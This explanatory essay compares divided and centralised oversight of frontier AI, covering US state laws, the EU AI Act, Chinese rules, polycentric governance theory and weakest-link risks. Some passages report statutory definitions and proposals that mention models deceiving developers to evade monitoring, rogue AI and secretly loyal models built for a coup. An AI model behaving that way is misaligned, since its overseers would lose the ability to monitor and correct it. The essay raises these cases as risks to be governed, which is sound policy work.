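# Decentralised AI governance and cooperation between major powers on AI risks

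## What does decentralised AI governance mean?

Decentralised AI governance divides oversight of artificial intelligence among several bodies, none of which has authority over all the others. These bodies may be national governments, states within a federation, specialised regulators, international organisations, companies or independent testers. In a fully centralised system, one institution, perhaps a world agency, would write and enforce the rules. Most real arrangements fall between the two. Relations between the United States and China matter to this topic because those two countries develop most of the world's frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time) and some of the dangers those models pose cross borders.

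### Governance, regimes and the scale from central to divided

"Governance" covers more than "government". *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) divides it into hard law (statutes and agency regulations) and soft law (technical standards, certifications, codes of conduct and principles), which mostly comes from industry, non-profit and standard-setting bodies. Scholars of international relations use "global governance" for coordination among actors with no shared authority above them. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) argues that many kinds of actor take part in governing AI, but states still decide what goes on the agenda, what the agreed text says and how to carry it out. On this view, companies and campaign groups count for less than states, although the term "global governance" can suggest they are equals.

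*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) defines terms for describing how concentrated this authority is. Centralisation is the degree to which a single institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of issues. Fragmentation is a patchwork of organisations that work on the same issue but differ in scope, membership and often rules. Following the political scientist Stephen Krasner, the paper defines a regime as the set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures, written or unwritten, on which actors' expectations converge in an area of international relations. A regime complex is a group of three or more regimes that deal with a common issue, share some members and interfere with one another, with no agreed hierarchy among them. "Fragmentation" and "decentralisation" can describe the same facts, though the first sounds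 like a fault and the second like a virtue.

World trade governance sits near the centralised end of the scale. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) share one body of rules, including the most-favoured-nation principle, which requires each member to treat all the others equally. Regional trade deals still exist alongside these rules, so even trade governance is not wholly centralised. It was less centralised at first, and the WTO grew over decades out of an earlier general agreement on tariffs and many regional, bilateral and sectoral treaties.

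Environmental treaties are closer to the decentralised end. Hundreds of them exist, each with its own meetings, secretariat and reporting duties, and no rule requires any of them to give way to the UN's environment programme when two treaties overlap. Internet governance looks similar. Governments and engineers deal with technical standards, cybercrime, human rights and warfare in different venues, and the UN forum that discusses all of these has no mandate to negotiate an agreement on any of them.

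Polycentric governance is the term for divided systems whose parts work together relatively well. In the standard account, by the political economist Elinor Ostrom, separate bodies form a polycentric system when they take account of one another by competing, trying different policies, learning from each other's results and settling their conflicts. Because an organisation chart does not show whether this is happening, Cihon and colleagues propose monitoring whether the bodies' rules contradict each other, whether the bodies take steps to complement each other, and whether anyone moves to fill the gaps.

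### Oversight, development and technology

"Decentralised" has at least three meanings when applied to AI. It can mean that oversight is divided, so that several bodies share the power to question, inspect or punish a developer. It can also mean that development is divided among many developers, rather than a handful of companies holding most of the computing power and talent. The phrase "decentralised AI" usually refers to the technology itself, either open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, or systems that run across many computers with no single owner.

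In other industries, the number of companies does not determine how many bodies oversee them. EDF runs all of France's commercial nuclear reactors, but its oversight is divided between a national safety authority and European inspectors, who check its nuclear material. In the United States, many drug companies compete, but a single federal agency decides which new drugs they may sell.

The same holds for AI. Someone who wants several regulators watching every frontier developer may still oppose open weights for the most capable models, because a regulator can order a company to fix a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall copies that other people have downloaded. Someone else may want both. California's legislature handled these questions separately in one bill, SB 53, which AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, lists as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). One part puts safety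 duties on frontier developers. Another, which takes effect only if the state funds it, orders a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access to computing power. The bill is neutral on openness. It counts a model as deployed once outsiders can use, modify or copy it, so a company that gave its weights away would owe the same safety report as one that sold access.

### The overseers of a model built in California

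A company with annual revenue above $500 million that starts to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations is a "large frontier developer" under the laws of California, New York and Illinois. All three laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

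The company's own safety team sees the model before anyone else. Management decides how much power the team has over a release, but SB 53, a California law in effect from January 1, 2026, gives the team's procedures some legal weight (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). The company must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it decides that a capability is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using the model internally. Each company sets its own thresholds, and California penalises it for breaking them or misleading the public about them. Employees who work on these risks can report concerns to the state Attorney General or a federal authority, and the company may not retaliate.

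Outside evaluators in California depend on companies to invite them. SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to third-party assessment and, when it releases a model, to summarise how far third parties were involved, but it gives evaluators no right to enter, test or publish.

State officials see more than the public does. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it picks, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. It must also report "critical safety incidents", which include theft of model weights or loss of control of a model when either leads to death or injury. They also include, even if nobody is hurt, a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test built to provoke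 such behaviour.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, with changes that brought the two closer, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The Act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, wherever the developer has its headquarters (New York State Senate, 2026). It creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services that can add reporting requirements, a power California's emergency office lacks. Large developers must also file a statement naming their major owners and contact people. By mid-November, registration was open and the Attorney General had formed a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

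Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed a law on frontier AI. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The auditor and the company may not hold a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents, and the company must publish a redacted version of the report. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's requirements, including its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. A company could therefore pass with a weak framework if it follows that framework fully.

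The main differences among the three laws are these:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027, with framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
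| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside check | Company discloses evaluators' involvement | Company discloses evaluators' involvement | The same disclosure, plus a yearly independent audit |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

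None of the three states approves models before release. New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate without a disclosure statement on file, but the statement is only a registration, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states' laws together still amount to a de facto national standard, because developers will offer the same models everywhere.

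This came about in a somewhat polycentric way. New York moved its definitions towards California's, and Illinois adopted most of both laws and added the audit. All three states also provide for developers to meet state duties by complying with an equivalent federal rule, though no federal regime exists yet. New York would still want copies of the incident reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal rule that included audits. The states lack a routine way to pool what they learn. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that they exchange confidential safety reports over a platform that financial regulators already use.

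Federal agencies have had fewer AI rules to enforce than the states. In autumn 2025, Faveri and colleagues found no federal law or regulation that applied specifically to large language models. President Trump had by then revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI. On December 11, 2025, he signed an order that directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but Congress could override them, and SB 53 itself gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that Congress was struggling to agree on federal standards. A year later, those standards still do not exist. The division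 of oversight in the United States is therefore partly an unplanned result of federal inaction, and a single federal statute could end it.

If the company offers its model in Europe, it also comes under a regulator with stronger powers than any of the states, whose laws rely mainly on what a company writes about its model. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most advanced models have had to assess and reduce "systemic risks" since August 2, 2025, and to notify the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model. For the first year, the Commission could only discuss compliance with them. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act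 Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also commission independent evaluations that extend to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for those inside regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. High-risk systems include software for screening job applicants, so a European recruiter who builds a hiring tool on the Californian model has another year before those rules apply, while the model's developer already faces enforcement.

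### A model built in China

A Chinese developer deals first with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. The administration and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023. The measures cover services for the public in mainland China and exempt models that a company develops but does not offer publicly. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. Officials may also require the provider to explain its training data and how its algorithm works. Since September 1, 2025, further rules have required labels on AI-generated content.

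Several ministries and provincial offices share this work, but this is hardly decentralised governance in the sense used here, because they all answer to the same central leadership. No Chinese province could pass a stricter law that the national government did not want, as Illinois did. Chinese models do become subject to independent oversight when they are offered abroad. The EU's AI Act applies to developers outside Europe that put their models on the European market, and a Chinese company above the size thresholds would have to file the same reports with New York as a Californian one if its model operated there.

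### Two claims that seem to conflict

Some people argue that oversight of AI should stay divided among many states, agencies, companies and independent bodies rather than pass to one central institution. Others, and sometimes the same people, argue that some AI risks cannot be contained unless the United States, China and other powers cooperate. These claims seem to conflict, because dividing oversight spreads authority widely, while cooperation between major powers requires a few governments to act together and answer for what happens on their territory. For example, California can fine a developer, but only the federal government could sign a treaty with China, and it would have to be able to promise that developers in California would comply.

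## Why divide oversight among many bodies?

The arguments for keeping oversight of AI divided support different kinds of division. Some are about treaties and how long they take to negotiate. Others are about the danger of giving one institution control of a very powerful technology. A good argument for letting several countries try different laws, for example, may not justify letting several laboratories build the same dangerous system.

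### Speed and brittleness

Frontier AI changes within months, but governments take years to set up an international institution. If rules have to keep up with the technology, smaller bodies that can start sooner look like the better choice. Cihon and colleagues cite climate and trade talks as evidence that international agreements are slow. Governments spent three years negotiating the Kyoto Protocol, which limits greenhouse gas emissions, and it took another eight to enter into force. If talks on an AI treaty started now and followed the same timetable, the treaty would take effect near the end of 2037. Trade talks grew longer as more countries joined. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 percent tariff cut, while the 125 parties to the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut. Talks on AI may be especially slow, because a few states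 have far more at stake than the rest and companies know more about the technology than governments do.

The trade figures are weaker evidence against central institutions than they first appear. Both sets of talks took place under the same general agreement on tariffs, so they show that large negotiations are slow, whatever kind of body results. The Uruguay Round also covered services and intellectual property, which the 1947 talks did not.

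A small group can make rules faster when its members already agree. California, New York and Illinois enacted their AI laws within a year of one another, while Congress could not agree on a federal one. But each state can bind only developers with some connection to its territory. If a danger could start anywhere, a rule passed quickly by a few states may not cover the most careless developer.

A central institution may also be brittle, breaking down or becoming useless when circumstances change. Its founders have to guess what it will need to do, and institutions are hard to reform later. The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, struggled in the 1990s to change who took part in its decisions and how it made rules. If one body handles every AI issue, a mistake in its design affects all of them and may last for decades. Cihon and colleagues add that the public failure of a flagship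 AI body could discredit better proposals, and that one that survives without achieving much can block a replacement. Their later article, *Fragmentation and the Future*, applies the same analysis to machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. It warns that locking in an inadequate structure could be worse than staying fragmented.

Dividing oversight among many bodies provides a backup only where their duties overlap. If only one of ten bodies checks whether companies guard their model weights, its failure leaves the weights unguarded, however well the other nine do their jobs. The whole system collapses only if all ten fail at once, but it can stop protecting people long before then.

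A central body can also stay flexible if its founding treaty includes expiry dates, regular renegotiation or parts that members can replace separately. Cihon and colleagues conclude that brittleness depends far more on such details than on centralisation itself. Divided systems can be rigid too. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the American policy researcher Dean Ball points out that many legal thresholds for "frontier" models would have missed the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from extra training after the main training run. The three American state laws share one computing threshold, so if it stops picking out the most dangerous models, it will fail in all three states at once.

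### Strict rules and wide membership

A powerful world agency for AI would need both strict rules and the leading AI states as members. Strict rules give those states a reason to stay out, and relaxing the rules to bring them in weakens the agency, so it will probably end up with only one of the two. A set of smaller agreements could let each state join those it finds acceptable.

The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change shows how accommodating one country can weaken a treaty's demands on every member. Its negotiators expected the US Senate to reject a treaty with binding targets, so they chose a system of "pledge and review" with few legal obligations, which the United States could join on the president's authority alone. The United States later left anyway. Cihon and colleagues contrast this with the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate, a smaller US-led group that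 obtained voluntary commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind. Some scholars believe it helped climate governance by getting round a deadlock at the UN. For military AI, some researchers have proposed separate treaties on testing standards for autonomous weapons, on liability and on limits to their use.

Splitting an agreement lets a state join the parts it accepts, but this does little if the state objects to the one part that matters. A government that wants autonomous weapons will reject limits on them in either a comprehensive treaty or a separate one, and it may sign a treaty on testing standards to look cooperative. States with a lead in autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare have broadly opposed binding limits on both. As Cihon and colleagues acknowledge, the obstacle may then be a conflict of interests, which no arrangement of institutions will remove.

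The trade-off between strict rules and broad membership is also less severe when an agreement needs only a few members. Two countries develop most frontier models, whereas almost every country emits greenhouse gases. A strict agreement between a handful of states could therefore cover most frontier development, at least until other countries catch up. But those states also have the most to lose from strict rules.

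### Experiment and learning

Nobody yet knows which rules make frontier AI safer. Separate authorities can try different rules at the same time, compare the results and copy what works, which a single authority with one rulebook cannot do. This is the main benefit Elinor Ostrom claimed for polycentric governance, and her theory has more field research behind it than any other argument for divided oversight.

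The theory began with American metropolitan areas, whose dozens of overlapping local governments many scholars in the 1950s considered chaotic. In 1961, Vincent Ostrom and two colleagues proposed that such an area could work as a coherent system if its governments took account of one another. *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (Ostrom, 2010) describes the research that followed. Studies of California's water industry in the 1960s found public and private agencies cooperating productively without a clear hierarchy. Elinor Ostrom's team then compared police departments serving similar neighbourhoods in the same metropolitan area, and never found a large department that outperformed the smaller ones in direct services to residents. A further study of 80 metropolitan areas found that departments rarely duplicated one another's services. Well-run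 areas included large units, but small and medium-sized ones were necessary too.

Ostrom's later work challenged the standard theory of collective action, which holds that people who share a resource will each take the short-term gain and leave the sacrifices to others unless an outside authority makes and enforces rules. Field studies and laboratory experiments found many free riders, but also surprisingly many small and medium-sized groups that cooperated. Groups tended to succeed when members understood the problem, knew who else was involved and could earn a reputation for keeping their word. Ostrom applied these findings to climate change, arguing that cities, states and companies should act without waiting for a global treaty. In 2005, for example, representatives of 18 large cities met in London to study policies such as London's charge for driving in the city centre, and the group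 grew into a lasting network for exchanging results.

Several differences limit how far this evidence applies to AI. Residents notice poor policing, and researchers can compare departments every year. AI catastrophes would be rare, so a state with bad rules could go a decade without one, and regulators would learn little from comparing states. They could learn more from frequent events. In a few years, they should be able to see whether New York's shorter deadline for incident reports produces more useful reports than California's, or whether Illinois's yearly audits find problems that company disclosures leave out.

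Small failures also matter less in most of the cases that Ostrom studied than they can in AI. A city that cuts its emissions makes some difference even if its neighbour does nothing, and it may save money on heating. But if one developer releases a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, ten others being careful does not undo the harm. Because there are few frontier developers, they should find it easier to build reputations and trust each other, but they compete fiercely and keep much of their work secret, so none can easily tell whether the others are keeping a promise.

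Ostrom herself wrote that polycentric systems are no panacea, that the global commons is far larger than the local ones she had studied, and that a climate treaty was still a vital missing step. Later researchers have questioned the evidence. In *Empirical Research on Polycentric Governance*, Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues observe that people often assume such systems are effective, and they identify critical gaps in the research. There is even less evidence on AI. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) adapts Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources to companies that use AI agents, but it relies mainly on mathematical models and covers how companies govern their own agents, so it is not a field study of AI overseers either.

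American states have themselves reduced the number of experiments by borrowing from one another's laws. Companies therefore don't have to follow three sets of rules, but there are also fewer differences to learn from.

### Capture and error

Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve an industry or another interest group instead of the public. Dividing oversight should make capture harder, because a lobbyist would have to win over several agencies instead of one. Cihon and colleagues give the example of undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic.

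Regulators can be captured without being corrupt. Ball notes that they often know less than the companies they oversee and find it hard not to defer to them. But Ball worries more about groups whose work AI threatens, such as doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies. If one agency regulated all frontier AI, each of these groups could press it for protection, such as a rule requiring a licensed professional to review an AI system's output. On this view, capture could make a central regulator too strict as easily as too lax.

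Dividing oversight does not always make capture harder. Cihon and colleagues concede that powerful actors can send representatives to every forum, while smaller ones cannot. The difficulty also depends on who can stop a release. A company has to capture all five of its overseers if any one of them can block a model, but only one if it can choose which of them it answers to.

An honest overseer can also make mistakes, and dividing oversight among several can reduce the risk that all of them miss a flaw. Suppose five overseers examine a model with a dangerous flaw, and each has a 40 percent chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.4^5, or about 1 percent. If all five rely on the same test, they all find the flaw or all miss it, so the chance stays at 40 percent and the four extra overseers add expense without improving detection.

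Real overseers would probably fall between these extremes. Suppose that existing tests cannot detect one in ten dangerous flaws. An overseer that misses 40 percent of all flaws must then miss one third of the detectable ones. Even if the overseers' mistakes on detectable flaws are independent, the probability that all five miss a flaw is 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)^5, or about 10 percent. Adding more overseers who use the same methods could not bring this below 10 percent, but a new kind of test might.

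Overseers can also make the opposite mistake and block a safe model. If each has a 0.1 probability of doing so, again independently, the result depends heavily on how many must agree:

| Who can stop a release | Chance of letting a dangerous model through | Chance of blocking a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer working alone | 40% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 1% | 41% |
| Any three of five acting together | 32% | 0.9% |

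Giving each overseer a veto catches almost every dangerous model but also stops about two in five safe ones. Companies and politicians probably wouldn't tolerate that for long. Requiring three votes nearly eliminates false alarms, but it lets through almost as many dangerous models as a single overseer would.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it matters whether the checks in a real system are independent. If three state offices all read the same company's safety framework, their checks are not independent. The EU's AI Office comes closer to an independent check when it evaluates a model itself, using tests it designed.

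### Concentrated power

Some people support dividing oversight because they fear what a single controller would do. They argue that very advanced AI could give its controller enormous military, economic and political power, which laws and internal rules may not restrain. They therefore think it is safer if several independent organisations hold comparable power and can resist one another.

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines this argument in detail in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The note compares a single merged Western project with several competing ones. After a merger, fewer outsiders would have both the skill to detect wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. With no competitors, the project could keep its best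 systems for itself instead of selling access to them. It would also work more closely with the US government, making the two less independent when they might otherwise have checked each other's power. In the worst case, a small group could use the project to carry out a coup, perhaps after training models to be secretly loyal to it.

A merged project could adopt safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, publishing its risk assessments, and accepting a ban on political lobbying or on investing in the media. Forethought doubts that these would hold, because the project could ignore them once it became powerful enough. A company with strong competitors has to offer its products widely to survive, and that pressure is harder to remove than a policy.

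The note leans against a merger but calls the question very uncertain. The answer depends partly on how likely AI systems are to escape human control. The note puts the chance of catastrophe from this at less than 10 percent. Someone with a much higher estimate might accept more concentrated power if it slowed a race between companies. They might also prefer a merger if only a single project could protect its model weights from theft, or if governments proved unable to regulate several competing projects. But a merger might not slow the wider race, since China could respond by combining its own projects and trying harder to steal the weights.

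This argument concerns who develops AI, and it applies only partly to who oversees it. A single regulator supervising five companies would not own their models, but it could still abuse its position, for example by refusing to let a rival of the government train a new model. Yet Forethought itself suggests that several projects could operate under one overseer, with governments restraining a race between them by requiring a central body's approval before any of them trained a much more capable system.

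Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI systems rapidly improve AI in an "intelligence explosion", the first project to build AGI could determine what happens next for the whole world. That project might choose to share its power, but nobody could force it to. Independent overseers would therefore have to gain real authority over the leading projects before that point. If progress were slower, competitors and governments would have more time to respond.

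In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes dividing AI development itself among a network of independent non-profit laboratories funded by several democracies. The laboratories would build safe AI systems that could defend people against "rogue" ones, which pursue harmful goals, whether or not a person intended them. If one democracy became a dictatorship, the others would still have AI of similar strength. If one laboratory accidentally created a rogue system, several equally capable systems could oppose it. The laboratories would also try different approaches and share their progress with each other, while keeping their defensive methods secret from outsiders. Their rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance.

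The network would still need an umbrella organisation to coordinate the laboratories, set their safety standards and perhaps pool their computing resources. Bengio wants the laboratories to be independent of any single government partly to avoid a single point of failure, but common standards and shared research could spread the same mistake to all of them. Adding laboratories also raises the risk that at least one will create a rogue system. If each had a 2 percent chance of doing so in a given year, the risk across five would be almost 10 percent. The proposal therefore depends on the defensive systems being able to contain an attack, which nobody has shown.

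Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, names three catastrophic risks: concentrated power, destructive chaos caused by weak actors, and loss of control to rogue AI. Spreading powerful AI more widely reduces the concentration of power but could increase the chaos. Restricting it to a few licensed laboratories has the opposite effect, and Bengio warned in 2023 that this could give the people who run those laboratories a dangerous amount of power.

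Political systems also limit how far this argument applies. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose a federal system of checks and balances among citizens, governments, companies and the most influential AI systems. They say their proposal presupposes liberal democracies with market economies. China's regulators all answer to one leadership, and dividing power in the United States or Europe would not change that.

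### Competing private overseers

Governments usually give each regulator a monopoly over its subject. Ball argues that a monopoly is as questionable in regulation as in other services, and that overseers would find better and cheaper methods if they had to compete. Under the 2025 proposal, a legislature would set up a commission to license several private overseers. Each would publish its own safety and security standards, and a developer could choose one overseer or none. An overseer would audit its clients every year and certify those that met its standards.

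In return, a certified developer would be protected from lawsuits for damages (tort liability) when a customer's misuse of its model caused the harm. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers, or harm from a developer's own use of its models. Ball compares AI with electricity and telephones, whose suppliers are not normally liable for crimes their customers commit with them. Overseers could specialise, for example in open-weight models, and use AI to design tests and monitor compliance. They would also work across state lines, so companies would not face a separate set of rules in each state.

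Developers who can choose their overseer might choose the most lenient one. Strict overseers would then lose clients and have to relax their standards to win them back. Ball proposes a collective penalty to deter this. If companies A and B both chose a lax overseer and a model from company B caused major harm, the commission could revoke the overseer's licence, and both companies would lose their legal protection. Company A would therefore have a reason to avoid an overseer with careless clients.

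This might deter a small developer from joining an overseer with a bad reputation. It would be a less convincing deterrent if most of the leading companies chose the same overseer, because revoking its licence would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once, and the commission might hesitate to act. Companies would know this and might feel safer sharing an overseer. The penalty would also usually follow a disaster, while the savings from lenient treatment would begin immediately. Ball says the commission should also audit overseers regularly, and the proposal's success would depend heavily on whether those audits caught weak standards before a disaster.

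Ostrom's climate research gives some reason to doubt private certification. Under the UN's Clean Development Mechanism, private consultants checked projects that earned credits for reducing emissions. Ostrom cites an evaluation of 93 randomly chosen projects, which found that in most cases the consultants lacked the necessary knowledge, were overworked and spent only a few hours on each case. Some manufacturers also appear to have produced a greenhouse gas mainly to earn credits for destroying it. Checking a frontier model is at least as difficult, and AI companies have more money at stake.

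The overseers would also need staff who understood frontier AI, and many candidates would have worked for the developers or own shares in them. Ball suggests making staff sell those shares, keeping people who recently left the industry off the boards, and capping the proportion of employees with an industry background. The Illinois rules on auditors' independence address part of this problem.

The commission would have authority over all the competing overseers, so the system would not be fully decentralised. Ball would deny the commission broad powers to write rules, so that politicians and lobbyists could not use it to control the industry. It would then have few ways, short of revoking a licence, to correct an overseer that was slightly too lax.

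## Where does divided oversight fail?

A commission like the one Ball proposes could revoke a lax overseer's licence, but no one has a similar power over a lax government. If one government lets a company publish a dangerous model, other countries face the danger too, however strict their own rules are. Divided oversight handles some problems better than this one, depending on how the efforts of separate bodies combine.

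### Total effort, best effort and weakest link

The economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods by how countries' efforts combine. Everyone can enjoy a public good whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Governments are therefore tempted to let others pay, and there is no world government to tax them all. In his chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett concludes that international arrangements must be self-enforcing, meaning that each member needs its own reasons to keep to them.

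Anomaly's (2009) review of Barrett's 2007 book *Why Cooperate?* describes a spectrum of global public goods. At one end, a single country's best effort is enough. One country with the right technology could deflect an asteroid heading for Earth, and would want to. In the middle are goods that depend on total effort, such as a stable climate. Large emitters have to cut back, but Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter much. At the other end, everyone's safety depends on the weakest link. Smallpox would have survived if a single country had failed to stop it. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* notes that the last naturally spreading case was in Somalia in 1977, when the country still had a government that could help. That government fell in 1991, and the article expresses doubt that the world could eradicate smallpox today.

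AI safety includes all three kinds of good. Shared safety research depends mostly on total effort. Each group that tests models or publishes a way to detect deception adds to the total, and a country that contributes nothing leaves it smaller but doesn't undo anyone else's work. The usual failure is underfunding. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues observe in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) that companies bear the costs of safety measures while others share the benefits, so companies and countries may all wait for someone else to pay. A great power might gain enough from safety research to fund much of it alone. But some safety research also makes models more capable, which gives governments a reason to keep it to themselves.

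Finding a defence against an AI-enabled attack depends mostly on the best single effort. If one company finds the flaw that an AI-written computer worm exploits and writes a repair, everyone can use it, even if nine other companies failed. Divided systems suit this problem because they make more attempts. But more attempts don't ensure that people use the defence, and a hospital that never installs the repair remains exposed.

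Containing a dangerous open-weight model is a weakest-link problem. If one country allows a developer to publish the weights of a model that can give expert-level help with a biological weapon, people everywhere can copy them. Other countries can ban the model, but a ban will hardly deter someone who is planning mass murder. Guarding unpublished weights from theft is similar, because a thief needs only one badly protected copy. A strong defence, such as a quickly made vaccine, would reduce the damage in either case.

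### Ten jurisdictions and one release

Several overseers with vetoes can make a disaster less likely, because a dangerous model gets through only if all of them miss the flaw. But when any one of them can allow the release, having more overseers can make a disaster more likely. Suppose ten jurisdictions each examine the same dangerous model, and each has a 0.1 probability of wrongly allowing its release, independently of the others. The probability that all ten refuse is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so the model is released about 65 percent of the time.

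The table varies the assumptions:

| Jurisdictions that can allow a release | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| Two, each wrong 10% of the time | 19% |
| Ten, each wrong 10% of the time | 65% |
| Twenty, each wrong 10% of the time | 88% |
| Ten, each wrong 1% of the time | 10% |
| Nine wrong 1% of the time, one wrong 50% of the time | 54% |
| Nine wrong 1% of the time, one wrong 10% of the time | 18% |

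The last two rows show why strict countries cannot solve the problem by becoming stricter. Even if the nine careful jurisdictions never made a mistake, the careless one would still allow half of all dangerous releases. Helping the careless one become average would do far more good.

A common test makes extra vetoes useless, but it helps here because all ten jurisdictions then make the same mistakes at the same time. If the test were wrong 10 percent of the time and all ten followed it, the chance of a release would fall from 65 percent to 10 percent. However, no jurisdiction would be using a different test that might have caught the remaining errors.

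These figures and the earlier ones are invented, and real decisions are not independent. A company that one country refuses can apply to another that it expects to be lenient, which makes the most lenient jurisdiction matter even more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists such regulatory arbitrage, in which firms relocate to avoid stricter rules, among the problems harder to address without strong international coordination.

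However, developers cannot easily move their data centres and staff, and most frontier developers are in two countries, so the two-jurisdiction row may describe the newest models better than the row for ten. But the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) observes that the most advanced systems are becoming more expensive while systems of any given ability are becoming cheaper. A few governments could therefore contain a new dangerous capability at first, but more and more countries would later be able to reproduce it.

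### Forum shopping

Governments also seek out international bodies with lenient or friendly rules. Cihon and colleagues identify four ways to do this: moving an issue to another body, abandoning a body, creating a new one, or working in several at once to make them compete. In the best-known case, developing countries wanted the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD) to deal with intellectual property in trade. Richer countries tried to move the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization, another UN body, and later to the WTO, and they prevailed despite developing countries' protests.

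The United States has led most successful moves of this kind, so having many forums tends to favour states that are already powerful. In 2018, for example, Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI. The United States vetoed it in 2019 at the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, and negotiations moved to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a larger group of mostly rich countries. Companies can also choose between forums. Leading AI firms sent representatives to the OECD's expert group on AI but did not seem to give the UN's internet forum the same priority.

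Changing forums can also help weaker parties escape a deadlock. Campaigners against landmines grew tired of slow UN talks and helped create a separate treaty banning the mines, which was signed in Ottawa in 1997. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have threatened to do the same. The landmine treaty has helped many people, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. An agreement reached by leaving out the states most able to cause harm does little to reduce a weakest-link danger.

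### Conflicting rules and too many meetings

Separate bodies can also work against each other unintentionally. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases, so the treaty was undermining efforts to limit climate change. Governments did not agree to phase HFCs down until the Kigali Amendment in 2016, which gave them many years to do it.

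The members of the Montreal Protocol resolved this conflict themselves, without a central environmental authority. A divided system can therefore correct its mistakes, though this correction took almost three decades. Centralised systems have a related problem. Cihon and colleagues report that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with the WTO. The WTO's rules are coherent within trade, partly at the expense of environmental policy.

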